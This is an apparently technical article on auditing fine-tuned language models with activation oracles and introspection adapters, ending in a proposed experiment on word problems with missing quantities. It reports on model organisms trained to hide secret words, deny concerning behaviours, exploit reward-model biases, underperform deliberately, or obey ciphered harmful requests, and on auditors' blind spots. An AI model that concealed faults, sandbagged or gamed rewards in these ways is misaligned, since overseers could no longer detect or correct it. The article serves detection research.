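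Testing the reader on the unmodified base model shows how often it reports a fault when there is none. A model with a different fault is a stricter comparison, because any fine-tuning shifts the activations, and the reader might give the same answer for every unfamiliar shift. Success is also better evidence when the reader has never encountered that kind of fault, because training on other models with the same kind of fault teaches it which answers are likely.

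All copies must also process the same words. A model with a finance fault may mention money in its reply, and a reader given the activations from that reply could again infer the fault from what the reply says. Researchers avoid this by taking activations from the prompt or by making every copy process the same prewritten reply.

A high S shows that the reader's output depends on the target's internal state. But the reader could still have detected only traces of financial vocabulary in that state and inferred the bad advice from them.

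### Secret words and bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The prompt was a demand for the word and contained no clue to it. The oracle received the fine-tuned model's activations on that prompt, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It had trained only on activations from the unmodified Gemma.

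The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. If every model has a different word, an oracle that always gave the same answer would score 5 percent, so the oracle must have used the activations. It did even better when it received only the activation of the control token that opens the model's turn, so the word was recoverable before the model had written anything.

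Two further tests separate reading from reasoning less clearly. In one, the model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it, and since there are only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. In the other, a version of Llama 3.3 70B follows a hidden instruction, which the oracle recovered 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. But the prompt contains that instruction in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, so an oracle that recovered the encoded text from the activations could in principle have decoded it itself.

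The best earlier text-only method had the model continue a message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks.

These secrets stand in for faults. To test actual faults, Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Ordinary chat made up half of the training data. As in the earlier finance example, the oracle received the difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's as each processed a request for a joke. The oracle described the difference ten times, and an agent based on GPT-5 used the descriptions to work out what the model had been trained on.

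Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The average was 2, the same as with an earlier method for interpreting activation differences and slightly better than with text-only questioning. A 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the training, such as finance. Higher grades required it to recognise that something was wrong with the model. So the oracle's descriptions led the agent to the topic, but usually not to the fault. Karvonen and colleagues point out that higher grades may have been unattainable, because only one of the six models misbehaved outside its own domain. But within their own domains, the models gave the bad advice that an auditor would want to find.

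### Traces on unrelated text

The earlier method comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each position j:

δ(j) = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

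The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the first few tokens have almost no context, so whatever δ contains comes from a change that is present in the fine-tuned model whatever text it reads. The team translated δ into words with Patchscopes, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk for higher returns. Across the models, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

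The team then gave these results to an agent and asked it what each of 33 test models had learned. The models included some with false beliefs, some with secret words and some that gave bad advice:

| What the agent had | Identified the broad objective | Identified it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
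| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Using activation differences and without asking any questions, the agent also recognised the bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models that gave bad advice. But it had read text that the models wrote under steering, which displayed their faults, so it could have inferred the problem from that text.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts better by keeping "baking" active all the time. To test this, they replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace is useful only for the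 narrow topic. The third, Gemma 3 1B, gave no clear result on web text, because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten on the topic was enough to make a significant difference, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. This agrees with the average of 2 in the activation oracle test, whose models had also learned from equal parts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Some of the test models also absorbed their false beliefs less well when the training was mixed, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.

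Many test models are therefore easier to read than a commercial model is likely to be. A constant direction for "baking", like the planted concept "pirate", is close to the best case for the read-time account. An oracle's success on such a model is weak evidence that it could read a fault that appears only in rare situations, or a mismatch that the target has to compute from its current input.

General chat made up 90 percent of the secret-word models' training data, and with that mix, recovering the word depended heavily on the prompt. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues report in a forum post that the oracles they tested on the same family of models could recover words when the prompt demanded the secret or asked for a hint, but recovered none when the prompt was unrelated. Without a strong constant trace, a reader can apparently find a concept only while the target is using it. A neutral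 prompt therefore keeps clues out of the text but may also leave the fault inactive.

### Adapters that make a model describe its own fault

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, have the faulty model describe itself instead of passing its saved activations to a separate reader. They add a small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, to the model and ask it in ordinary language whether it has any unusual tendencies.

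A base model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B, is fine-tuned into many models with known behaviours. One introduces errors when asked to fix spelling, another downplays fire risks, and others harmlessly mention tidal pools in any context. Each fine-tuned model M + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the change that produced its behaviour, is paired with a first-person description yᵢ, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm."

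The team then trains a single adapter A on all these models together. At each step it attaches A to several of them, asks a general question x, and adjusts only A to reduce

L(A) = average of −log p(yᵢ | x), with p from the model M + Δᵢ + A

Since A is the same for every model, it can't just memorise one description. To answer correctly each time, it has to use what differs between the models, which is Δᵢ.

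A second stage of training discourages false reports. The adapter describes models the team held back from the first stage, and another model rates each description from 1 to 10. The team then pairs descriptions rated at least 7 with ones rated at least 2 points lower, and trains the adapter to prefer the higher-rated description in each pair.

The team compared the adapter with other auditing tools on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 concerning behaviours, all trained to deny them. An agent that could question a model and use one auditing tool made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59 percent of the time with the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best of the tools that used a model's internals, such as activation oracles. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description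 for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter also worked on some faults very unlike its training examples. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one of the five was right 57.8 percent of the time. The adapter's answers never mentioned the cipher. In one success, the correct guess was that the model follows requests without questioning them. The top guess in that case was that the model downplays medical emergencies, which was made up. Judging the 57.8 percent requires knowing how often the same procedure produces such a broad guess for a harmless model.

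Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, it reported exploiting 16 of them, compared with 2 without it. It never reported that the aim was to get high scores.

The adapter had more trouble with two models that deliberately underperformed. With the adapter, these models reported some kind of underperformance in 33.0 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for similar AuditBench models without that fault. The details were mostly wrong, and the answers copied the form of the adapter's training examples, in which a model fails on one subject unless the user supplies a password. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned models for comparison and warn that the adapter may have responded to some incidental similarity.

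False reports are the method's main weakness. When the team attached the adapter to the unmodified base model, it often reported faults from its training set. Adding harmless role-play models to the training also reduced its reports of one group of AuditBench faults from 40.5 to 25.6 percent, although the models under test were the same. The adapter's answers evidently depend on its training data as well as on the model it is reading.

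The gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of fault is further evidence of this. An adapter for Qwen3 14B trained on seven categories of fault correctly described 64.4 percent of new faults from those categories, but the rate levelled off at about 10 percent on the unfamiliar faults in AuditBench. Part of the adapter's success on familiar categories may come from knowing what sort of answer to expect, so a reader that has never seen the kind of fault is a useful control.

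### Was the fault stored, or did the model infer it?

A model could describe its flaw correctly because it already represented the flaw before it began to answer. It could also infer the flaw as it answers, for instance by working out how it would respond to a typical request. Or it might display the flaw by accident. A model that brings up tidal pools in every conversation will probably mention them when asked about its quirks, whether or not it represents this as a habit.

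Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. When they replaced the adapter on Qwen3 14B with a single fixed vector added at layer 20, correct reports were about 2.4 times as frequent as with no adapter. The smallest possible LoRA adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector can make some answers more common, but it can't identify which fault a particular model has, so most of the specific content must come from the fine-tuned model.

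This shows where the information comes from, but not when the description of the flaw forms. The vector might amplify a description that is already there, or it might start a search that leads to one. Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse at later layers. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode", which needs enough remaining layers to affect the answer. Those layers could be carrying a stored signal to the output or inferring the flaw.

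One example provides more direct evidence. The behaviour was to add a warning to every sentence about hazards and protective gear. The team used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to an intermediate activation to see which words it favours. Even without the adapter, words related to the warnings appeared at tokens of the question, before the model had written anything, but they faded before the last layers. With the adapter, they became stronger and reached the output.

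This fits the read-time account, but it is only one behaviour, and the list of related words had about 1,650 entries. Running the same test on a model with a different quirk would show how often those words appear without this one. Like the constant "baking" trace, the words could also show that the model is representing protective gear without showing that it represents its warnings as unusual.

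Probing a model's state before it generates its first word would help to separate these explanations. AuditBench suits this test because it has four versions of each of its 14 behaviours, each trained differently. Researchers could ask every model the same question, take the activation at the last token of the prompt, and train a probe to identify the behaviour in three of the versions. They would then test the probe on the fourth, so that it couldn't succeed by relying on features specific to the models used to train it.

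If the probe succeeded with the adapter off, the behaviour was decodable before the model began to report on itself. If it succeeded only with the adapter on, the adapter had made the model compute the answer while processing the question. If it failed both ways but succeeded once the model had written a sentence of its report, the better explanation would be that the model inferred the behaviour while writing, unless the probe was just picking up words from that sentence. With only three training models per behaviour, a failed probe would be weak evidence.

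### Readers that leave a fault out

A reader can also fail to report something that is plainly in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows how training can cause this. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained separate oracles on activations from the different models, always with the same questions and answers. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become a specialist in reading it, but the opposite happened. For models that had learned only to play the game and give hints, the averages over words and types of prompt were:

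| Whose activations the oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. With models that refused to give hints, all oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

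The first row shows that the activations contained the word in a form that an oracle could verbalise. The original oracle still recovered the word well when the team made every hint-giving model process the same reply, such as "I understand," so it was not relying only on the hints. Linear probes on the models' activations were also more than 98 percent accurate. The team warns that the same models appeared in the probes' training and test data, so the probes may have recognised individual models instead of words. Probes also transferred between models trained in different ways, which partly addresses this concern.

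The more surprising claim is that the word can still be decoded from the oracle that fails to output it. A linear probe at layer 33 of the "leaf" oracle identified the secret word 93.0 percent of the time on activations from hints, nearly the same as for the original oracle. Under the logit lens at the same layer, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the original oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle.

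The probe result is weaker than it looks, because the probe received the average of the oracle's activations over the words of its *answer*. If an oracle regularly says "tree" when the secret is "leaf", a probe can learn to predict "leaf" from "tree". One sign that this happened is that probes at layer 4 were already about 98 percent accurate, although the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, according to the paper's appendix. If the appendix is right, layer 4 could have received information about the secret only through words the oracle had already written. Probing the oracle just before its answer diverges would avoid the problem.

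The team got better evidence by switching off the oracle's learned changes a few layers at a time and measuring how probable the secret word became. Switching them off in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, while doing so in the early layers didn't help. The information needed to name the word was therefore still available to the oracle, but training had changed what the middle layers did with it. The oracle also tended to be confident in its wrong answers, so an auditor couldn't have recognised the failure from low confidence.

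Fornasiere and colleagues found the same blind spot when they built the oracle on a faulty model. They used small OLMo 2 models with either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in other models, even those that had learned it through a different kind of training. But it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built on a neutral model did. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Oracles built on secret-word models gave a similar result, though they were also somewhat worse at finding other models' words.

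Fornasiere and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose the activation for a prompt x is

h(x) = m + d(x)

where m is the model's average activation and d(x) is what the particular prompt adds. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the right answers depend on d(x) and never on m. The oracle therefore learns to ignore m. If Italian food is present in nearly every activation, it effectively belongs to m, and the oracle learns to ignore it as well.

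An oracle built on a secret-keeping model might instead have inherited that model's training to hide its secret. That doesn't explain the Italian-food result, because nobody trained those models to hide their preference. It is also an unlikely explanation for the results in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, whose oracles were adapters on the ordinary Qwen3 8B and received nothing from the secret-keeping models except activations. If oracles learn to ignore whatever is always present, that explains both sets of results.

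Introspection adapters have a milder version of the problem. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as base models and trained adapters on further fine-tuned versions of them, so the flaw was present throughout training. The adapters reported it in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the flaw was added only after the adapters were trained. Without an adapter, the models never reported it.

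This matters for audits because most tests start from a clean model and add a fault, while a commercial model may have picked up its faults gradually or during its initial training. An auditor may then have no clean version to build the reader on and no original to subtract. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could also be affected, because if a fault adds the same component to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to supply that component itself, and the verbalizer earns no reward for mentioning it. Researchers could check this by training an NLA on one of the Italian-food models.

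## How would an experiment decide between the two readings?

A word problem with a missing quantity is a good test case for the two accounts because the flaw is in the prompt before the target answers, researchers can add or remove it, and targets seem to represent it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the prompt in six open models. Probes trained to recognise unanswerable problems in one set of maths questions also recognised them in another, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. The missing-information test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* instead took activations from neutral phrases inside a solution, where nobody had shown that the flaw could be decoded.

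The design below makes every measurement on the same problems. Its numbers are invented, except those that come from a named study.

### The problems

The problems come in sets of four, or quartets. Every problem in one quartet begins "Mara loads 12 boxes of apples onto her cart and sells them all." One of two statements follows, and then one of two questions:

| | How much lighter is the cart at the end of the day? | How much money has Mara taken at the end of the day? |
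|---|---|---|
| **Each box weighs 3 kilograms.** | complete | the price is missing |
| **Each box sells for 3 euros.** | the weight is missing | complete |

Neither the statement nor the question alone shows whether something is missing, because the flaw is a mismatch between them, like the two-bit mismatch between Opus's answer and the tool's. Every sentence occurs equally often in complete and incomplete problems, so a logistic regression on word counts can do no better than give each problem a 50 percent chance of being incomplete.

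Existing datasets are less strict. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) deleted one number from problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. *When Not to Answer* (2024) used 1,000 pairs of answerable and altered problems, where missing key information was one of five kinds of defect. Deleting a number makes a problem shorter, so a reader could score well by noticing that it contains fewer numbers than usual.

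All four problems in a quartet have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Kamiński and colleagues' word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.24 on one set of minimally edited pairs. A score so far below 0.5 probably means that the split divided many pairs, and that the classifier gave those test problems the labels of their near-identical twins, which were always wrong.

Suppose the researchers write 20 quartets for each of 20 types of problem, such as weights and prices or speeds and distances. They use 15 types (1,200 problems) for training and the other 5 (400 problems) for testing. *MIRA-Math* (2026) could supply harder material. It has 2,310 problems with missing information in 22 types, from resistor networks to recurrences, but the researchers would have to complete the quartets themselves.

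The test types matter because a probe can score well on data like its training set and still perform close to chance on other data. Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. These probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 on their own dataset, but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

### The extraction point

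Every prompt ends with the same instruction, for example "Work out the answer and write it as a single number, without units and without any explanation," followed by the control tokens that open the target's turn. The reader receives the activations of only these tokens, about 20 in all, taken before the target writes anything. The words are the same in all 1,600 problems, so recovering them doesn't help the reader. Bauer and colleagues recommend using at least 20 tokens. Their oracles did best with activations from about 62 percent of the way through the target's layers, but the researchers running this experiment should choose the layer using the training types.

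Much of a target model's answer can be determined before it writes any reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used linear probes at the last token before the written reasoning to predict models' final answers.

The same extraction point would be less suitable for a wrong product, because a target may judge its own answer only after writing it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found only a weak representation of confidence at the token just before the answer, and intervening there didn't change the confidence the model stated. The representation that did affect the stated confidence appeared after the answer.

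After saving the activations, the researchers let the target answer and record whether it mentions the missing quantity. They still need the probe, because the answer may not show whether the target recognised the flaw. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models, asked them to explain why a question had no answer, and found that they sometimes recognised the flaw even when they went on to answer.

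### Predictions in advance

The researchers write down what each account predicts before they look at the test problems. For example, the read-time account could predict that the flaw probe reaches at least 70 percent on the new types, that the reader does nearly as well in its first token as after 200 tokens, and that removing the probe's direction worsens the reader's performance much more than removing a random direction.

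Kamiński and colleagues committed each decision rule to version control before the analysis. Under one rule, four of six models seemed to represent different kinds of unanswerability separately, but all six did when the team chose the layer using only the training dataset. A decision rule should therefore specify how the layer is chosen.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked an oracle whether its target was going to say "walk" or "drive", and tested which answer the oracle gave more often when the activations had nothing to do with either. Jo had decided in advance how to interpret a share of 40 to 60 percent for "walk", and a share of 70 percent or more, but the actual share was 17 percent, which fell outside both ranges. A rule for interpreting the experiment needs to cover every possible result.

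### What to measure

The reader is an activation oracle that learns from the training problems to judge whether a problem is complete. The researchers also ask it which of four quantities, such as the price of a box or the distance to the market, is missing. Oracles often have a default answer, so the researchers set the threshold between "complete" and "incomplete" on the problem types used in training.

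The wording of the question can decide the result. Jo gave an oracle activations from tokens where the target was already writing its answer, "walk". The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. The experiment therefore needs a positive control that uses the exact wording of the test. The researchers could add "The price of a box is not given" to some prompts and check that the reader reports it.

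The researchers try several text-only controls and keep the one that does best on the training types. One is a copy of the target that learns from the same 1,200 problems but receives the full prompt as text, with the same questions and the same room to write. They also try a larger model and a simple instruction to look for missing information. Simple instructions can be hard to beat. When Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when a model should decline to answer, a one-line prompt asking it to abstain worked better.

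A further control answers from text rebuilt from the activations, using the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues.

Giving the reader activations from a different type of problem shows how often it can guess the answer from the question alone. The question about completeness doesn't need this test because its wording is the same for every problem, so a reader that ignored its activations would always give the same answer and score 50 percent. The question about the missing quantity does need it, because its options may hint at the answer. A reader might rule out the distance to the market as irrelevant, then guess between price and weight and be right half the time. Natural language autoencoders need a similar baseline for their reconstruction scores. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares these scores with the average similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations.

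A logistic regression probe for the flaw learns to separate complete from incomplete problems on the 15 training types and is tested on the other 5.

One probe identifies the quantity the problem states, and another identifies the quantity the question requires. These labels differ between test types, so the researchers train and test the probes within each type, using different quartets for training and testing. As a baseline, they also train the same probes on word counts. If the questions are worded in many ways, the word-count probe might identify the required quantity only 70 percent of the time. A score of 95 percent from the activations would then show that the target model had computed that quantity.

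### The reader's own clock

None of these measurements shows when the reader reaches its conclusion. The most direct test is to have it choose at different points in its answer.

In the first condition, the oracle has to choose between the two verdicts immediately. The researchers label the verdicts A and B, compare the probabilities of these letters as the oracle's first token, and average over both labellings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* made a similar comparison with two words. In the other conditions, the oracle first writes 20 or 200 tokens about the problem and then makes the same choice.

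If the score is 79 percent for the first token and 80 percent after 200 tokens, the oracle didn't need the text it wrote. If the score rises from 58 to 80 percent, the oracle may have inferred the flaw while writing. For example, it might write that the boxes weigh 3 kilograms, then that the question is about money, and then conclude that the price is missing.

But a rise could also come from easier expression. An oracle that has learned to begin its descriptions with a topic may be unable to report a flaw in its first word, even if the flaw is plain in the activations. The final answer therefore has to be a choice between fixed options in every condition. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that scoring a list of possible answers gave higher accuracy than free text on every oracle they tested. Comparing a free description of 200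 tokens with a single letter would change both the format and the length.

Fixed options don't completely remove the ambiguity, because writing about the problem may also help the oracle use a signal it already has. The researchers can give the text control the same three lengths. If the control improves as much as the reader, the reader's gain looks like ordinary reasoning about a problem it has recovered.

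Filler tokens help separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of writing text. The researchers put 20 or 200 dots between the question and the choice, where the oracle would otherwise write text. The dots give the oracle more positions at which to compute, but no words in which to express or record anything. If 200 dots raise the score about as much as 200 tokens of text, the extra computation is responsible.

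If the dots make no difference, the result is much less informative, because many models can't use them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced models' written reasoning with dots, up to the token length of the longest reasoning, and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can do as well with dots as with written reasoning on certain tasks, but these were small models trained specifically to use the dots.

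More recent models can benefit without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. On these tasks, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on a letter puzzle but not on addition. Most published oracles are far smaller than either model, so researchers running this experiment should first check whether their oracle benefits from dots when it solves problems from text. If it doesn't, they can train it with dots in its prompt or leave this condition out.

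An experiment can also look for the inference itself at the dots. Brauer and colleagues decoded the activations at the filler positions while DeepSeek added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The two numbers appeared first, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the two numbers could still be decoded but the sum could not. If an oracle infers a missing price, the stated and required quantities should likewise become decodable at its dots before the flaw does. On the read-time account, the flaw should be decodable from the start because it arrives with the injected activations.

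No published experiment seems to have varied the length of an oracle's answer while keeping the activations it reads fixed. The closest work, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, interrupts the target model instead. It forces two large reasoning models to answer partway through their reasoning and compares these answers with the predictions of probes. The same procedure would work on a reader. Forcing it to choose after every 20 tokens would show whether its verdict changes before or after it has written down the evidence for that verdict.

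### Removing the probed direction

The last step tests whether the reader uses what the probe found. The researchers first compute the average difference between incomplete and complete training problems, separately for each token position:

v = average h(incomplete) − average h(complete)

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) derives candidate directions for unanswerable questions in this way. Let u be v scaled to length 1 and m the average of all the activations. The researchers then replace each saved activation h with

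h′ = h − ((h − m) · u) u

This sets the component along u to its average value and leaves everything else unchanged. On the training problems, complete and incomplete items now have the same average activation, and a logistic regression can't do better than a constant guess. To check that the removal also works on the test types, the researchers train a new probe on some of the edited test quartets and test it on the rest. It should score about 50 percent.

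The researchers remove the flaw direction from the saved activations after the target has finished, so the change affects only the reader. If the reader's score drops from 80 to 57 percent, while removing random directions of the same kind barely affects it, the reader relied on the flaw direction. They should also confirm that the ingredient probes still work after the edit, because the score may have dropped if the edit removed the ingredients too.

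Next, the experimenters restore the flaw direction and remove the directions for the ingredients. A reader that translates a stored conclusion should do nearly as well as before, because the conclusion is still there, while one that compares the stated quantity with the required quantity should fail. The two accounts predict opposite results for both removals, so this pair of tests is the most informative in the design.

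### Four patterns and what they mean

The table shows invented scores for four possible outcomes. Each score is the percentage of the 400 test problems that a method classifies correctly, and chance is 50 percent.

| Measurement | Read-time | Inference from recovered text | Inference from ingredients in the activations | Present but not said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, after 200 tokens | 80 | 73 | 80 | 52 |
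| Reader, first token | 79 | 56 | 58 | 51 |
| Text control, after 200 tokens | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Text rebuilt from the activations | 60 | 73 | 60 | 60 |
| Probe for the flaw | 88 | 52 | 53 | 88 |
| Probes for the ingredients | 95 | 72 | 95 | 95 |
| Reader without the flaw direction | 57 | 73 | 79 | 52 |
| Reader without the ingredient directions | 78 | 68 | 56 | 52 |

In the read-time column, a simple probe finds the flaw, the reader reports it immediately, and the report depends on the direction the probe found.

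When the reader works from recovered text, it does no better than a model given the original text, and the recovered text is good enough to explain its score. The ingredient probes score 72 percent, hardly more than the 70 percent possible from word counts, so the target has added little that the reader could use.

When the reader works from ingredients, it beats the text control because the target has already computed which quantity the question requires. But the target hasn't compared that quantity with the stated one, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can find. The reader makes the comparison, and its score falls when the researchers remove the ingredients.

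In the last column, the probe finds the flaw but the reader doesn't report it. Before calling this a blind spot, the researchers have to check the positive control, since the reader may not understand the question. They should also record the probability and rank of the right answer, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* did for its secret words.

### One comparison in full

The reader gets 320 of the 400 problems right, and the text control 290. Since both answered the same problems, the researchers should compare them problem by problem:

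| | Control right | Control wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| **Reader wrong** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total** | 290 | 110 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 90 problems on which exactly one of the two is right. If they were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to favour the reader as the control, so we would expect a split of about 45 to 45. The actual split is 60 to 30. With a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference because the counts are whole numbers, the statistic is

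(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 29² / 90 ≈ 9.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Here p is about 0.002, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 20 planned comparisons. Li and colleagues used the same test with a Bonferroni correction to compare their readers with text-only models. The reader's lead is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 12.

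This calculation treats the 400 problems as independent, but they come in quartets. In the worst case, all four problems in a quartet always favour the same side. The 90 problems would then amount to only 22 or 23 independent observations, and the statistic without the correction would fall from 10 to 2.5, which isn't significant. The researchers should therefore resample whole quartets when they calculate the uncertainty. Generalising to new types of problem is even harder, because the test contains only five types.

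If the result holds up, the reader classified more problems correctly than this particular text control did, by more than chance would explain. The activations gave it something that the control didn't get from the text. But the table of four patterns has the same two scores, 80 and 73 percent, in the columns for read-time and inference from ingredients, so the comparison can't be used to tell whether the target had noticed that the price was missing or had only worked out that the question required one. A better text control might also close the gap.

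The 260 problems that both got right are compatible with either account. If the flaw probe succeeds on most of the 30 problems that only the control got right, the activations contained information about the flaw that the reader missed.

Even if the 90 problems had split 45 to 45, the confidence interval for the difference would extend almost 5 points in each direction. The researchers can therefore claim that the reader is no better than the text control only if they decided in advance how small a difference they would ignore.

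### Mixed results

Real results will rarely match a single column. If the reader scores 80 percent, removing the flaw direction might lower its score to 68, and removing the ingredients instead might lower it to 66. The reader would then be using both, perhaps reading the flaw in easy problems and working it out in others. The researchers could test this by dividing the problems by how confident the flaw probe is. On the read-time account, the reader's first-token score should be high where the probe is confident and near chance where it isn't. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern, so the researchers should compare problems on which the text control scores equally well.

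The flaw probe could also work on the training types but fail on the new ones, while the reader succeeds on both. The target may represent a missing price and a missing speed differently. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes trained on single questions transferred very poorly to conversations that reveal a problem bit by bit. At the layers where the probes had worked best, their AUROCs were only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of four models. Training a new probe on each test type would show whether the flaw is decodable there. If it is, the evidence supports the read-time account for that type, but not a general signal for missing information.

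The hardest result to interpret would be the intermediate case, in which the reader scores 78 percent in its first token but the linear probe for the flaw scores 53. Either the reader combined the ingredients in a single pass or the target stored the flaw nonlinearly. If the researchers try a small neural network as the probe, they need a meaningless label as a control. For example, the seller could be called Mara in half of the problems and Tom in the other half, with the label set to 1 if Mara sells by weight or Tom sells by price. Computing this label would not help the target solve the problem. If the network learns it as easily as the real label, the network is probably doing the combining in both cases. The target has probably done part of the combining if the network does far better on the real label.

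### What a missing control rules out

Few teams will run the whole design, so it helps to know which conclusion depends on which part.

| Without this | Researchers can't conclude that |
|---|---|
| Balanced quartets | the reader or the probe responded to the missing quantity and not to some other difference in wording |
| New problem types | the target has a general representation of missing information |
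| A text control with equal training | the activations gave the reader anything that the text did not |
| Swapped activations | the reader named the missing quantity without guessing from the options |
| A positive control | a reader that reports nothing overlooked the flaw, or that the flaw was absent |
| A probe for the flaw | the target had represented the flaw in a simple form |
| Probes for the ingredients | the target supplied the parts from which the reader inferred the flaw |
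| Fixed options at every length | a gain from longer answers comes from reasoning and not from easier expression |
| Removal of the flaw direction | the reader used the representation that the probe found |

Jo's experiment shows how much one of these gaps can matter. The target, Qwen3 8B, had to say whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Only driving makes sense, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. From activations just before Qwen stated its recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for activations from unrelated prompts. It also predicted "walk" in 5 of the 6 cases where Qwen went on to say "drive".

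Jo concludes that the oracle detected an early commitment to walking, which Qwen sometimes overcame by reasoning. To rule out text recovery, Jo shows that the oracle often output "walk" even when the words at the extraction point included "drive". But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 8B. If it recovered only the gist of the question from the activations and answered it, it would nearly always output "walk", whatever Qwen was about to answer. For the 5 cases in which Qwen chose driving, this would be at least as good an explanation as an early commitment. The unrelated prompts don't rule it out, because they don't contain the question. Giving the oracle the question as text, without activations, would show how often it answers "walk" by itself.
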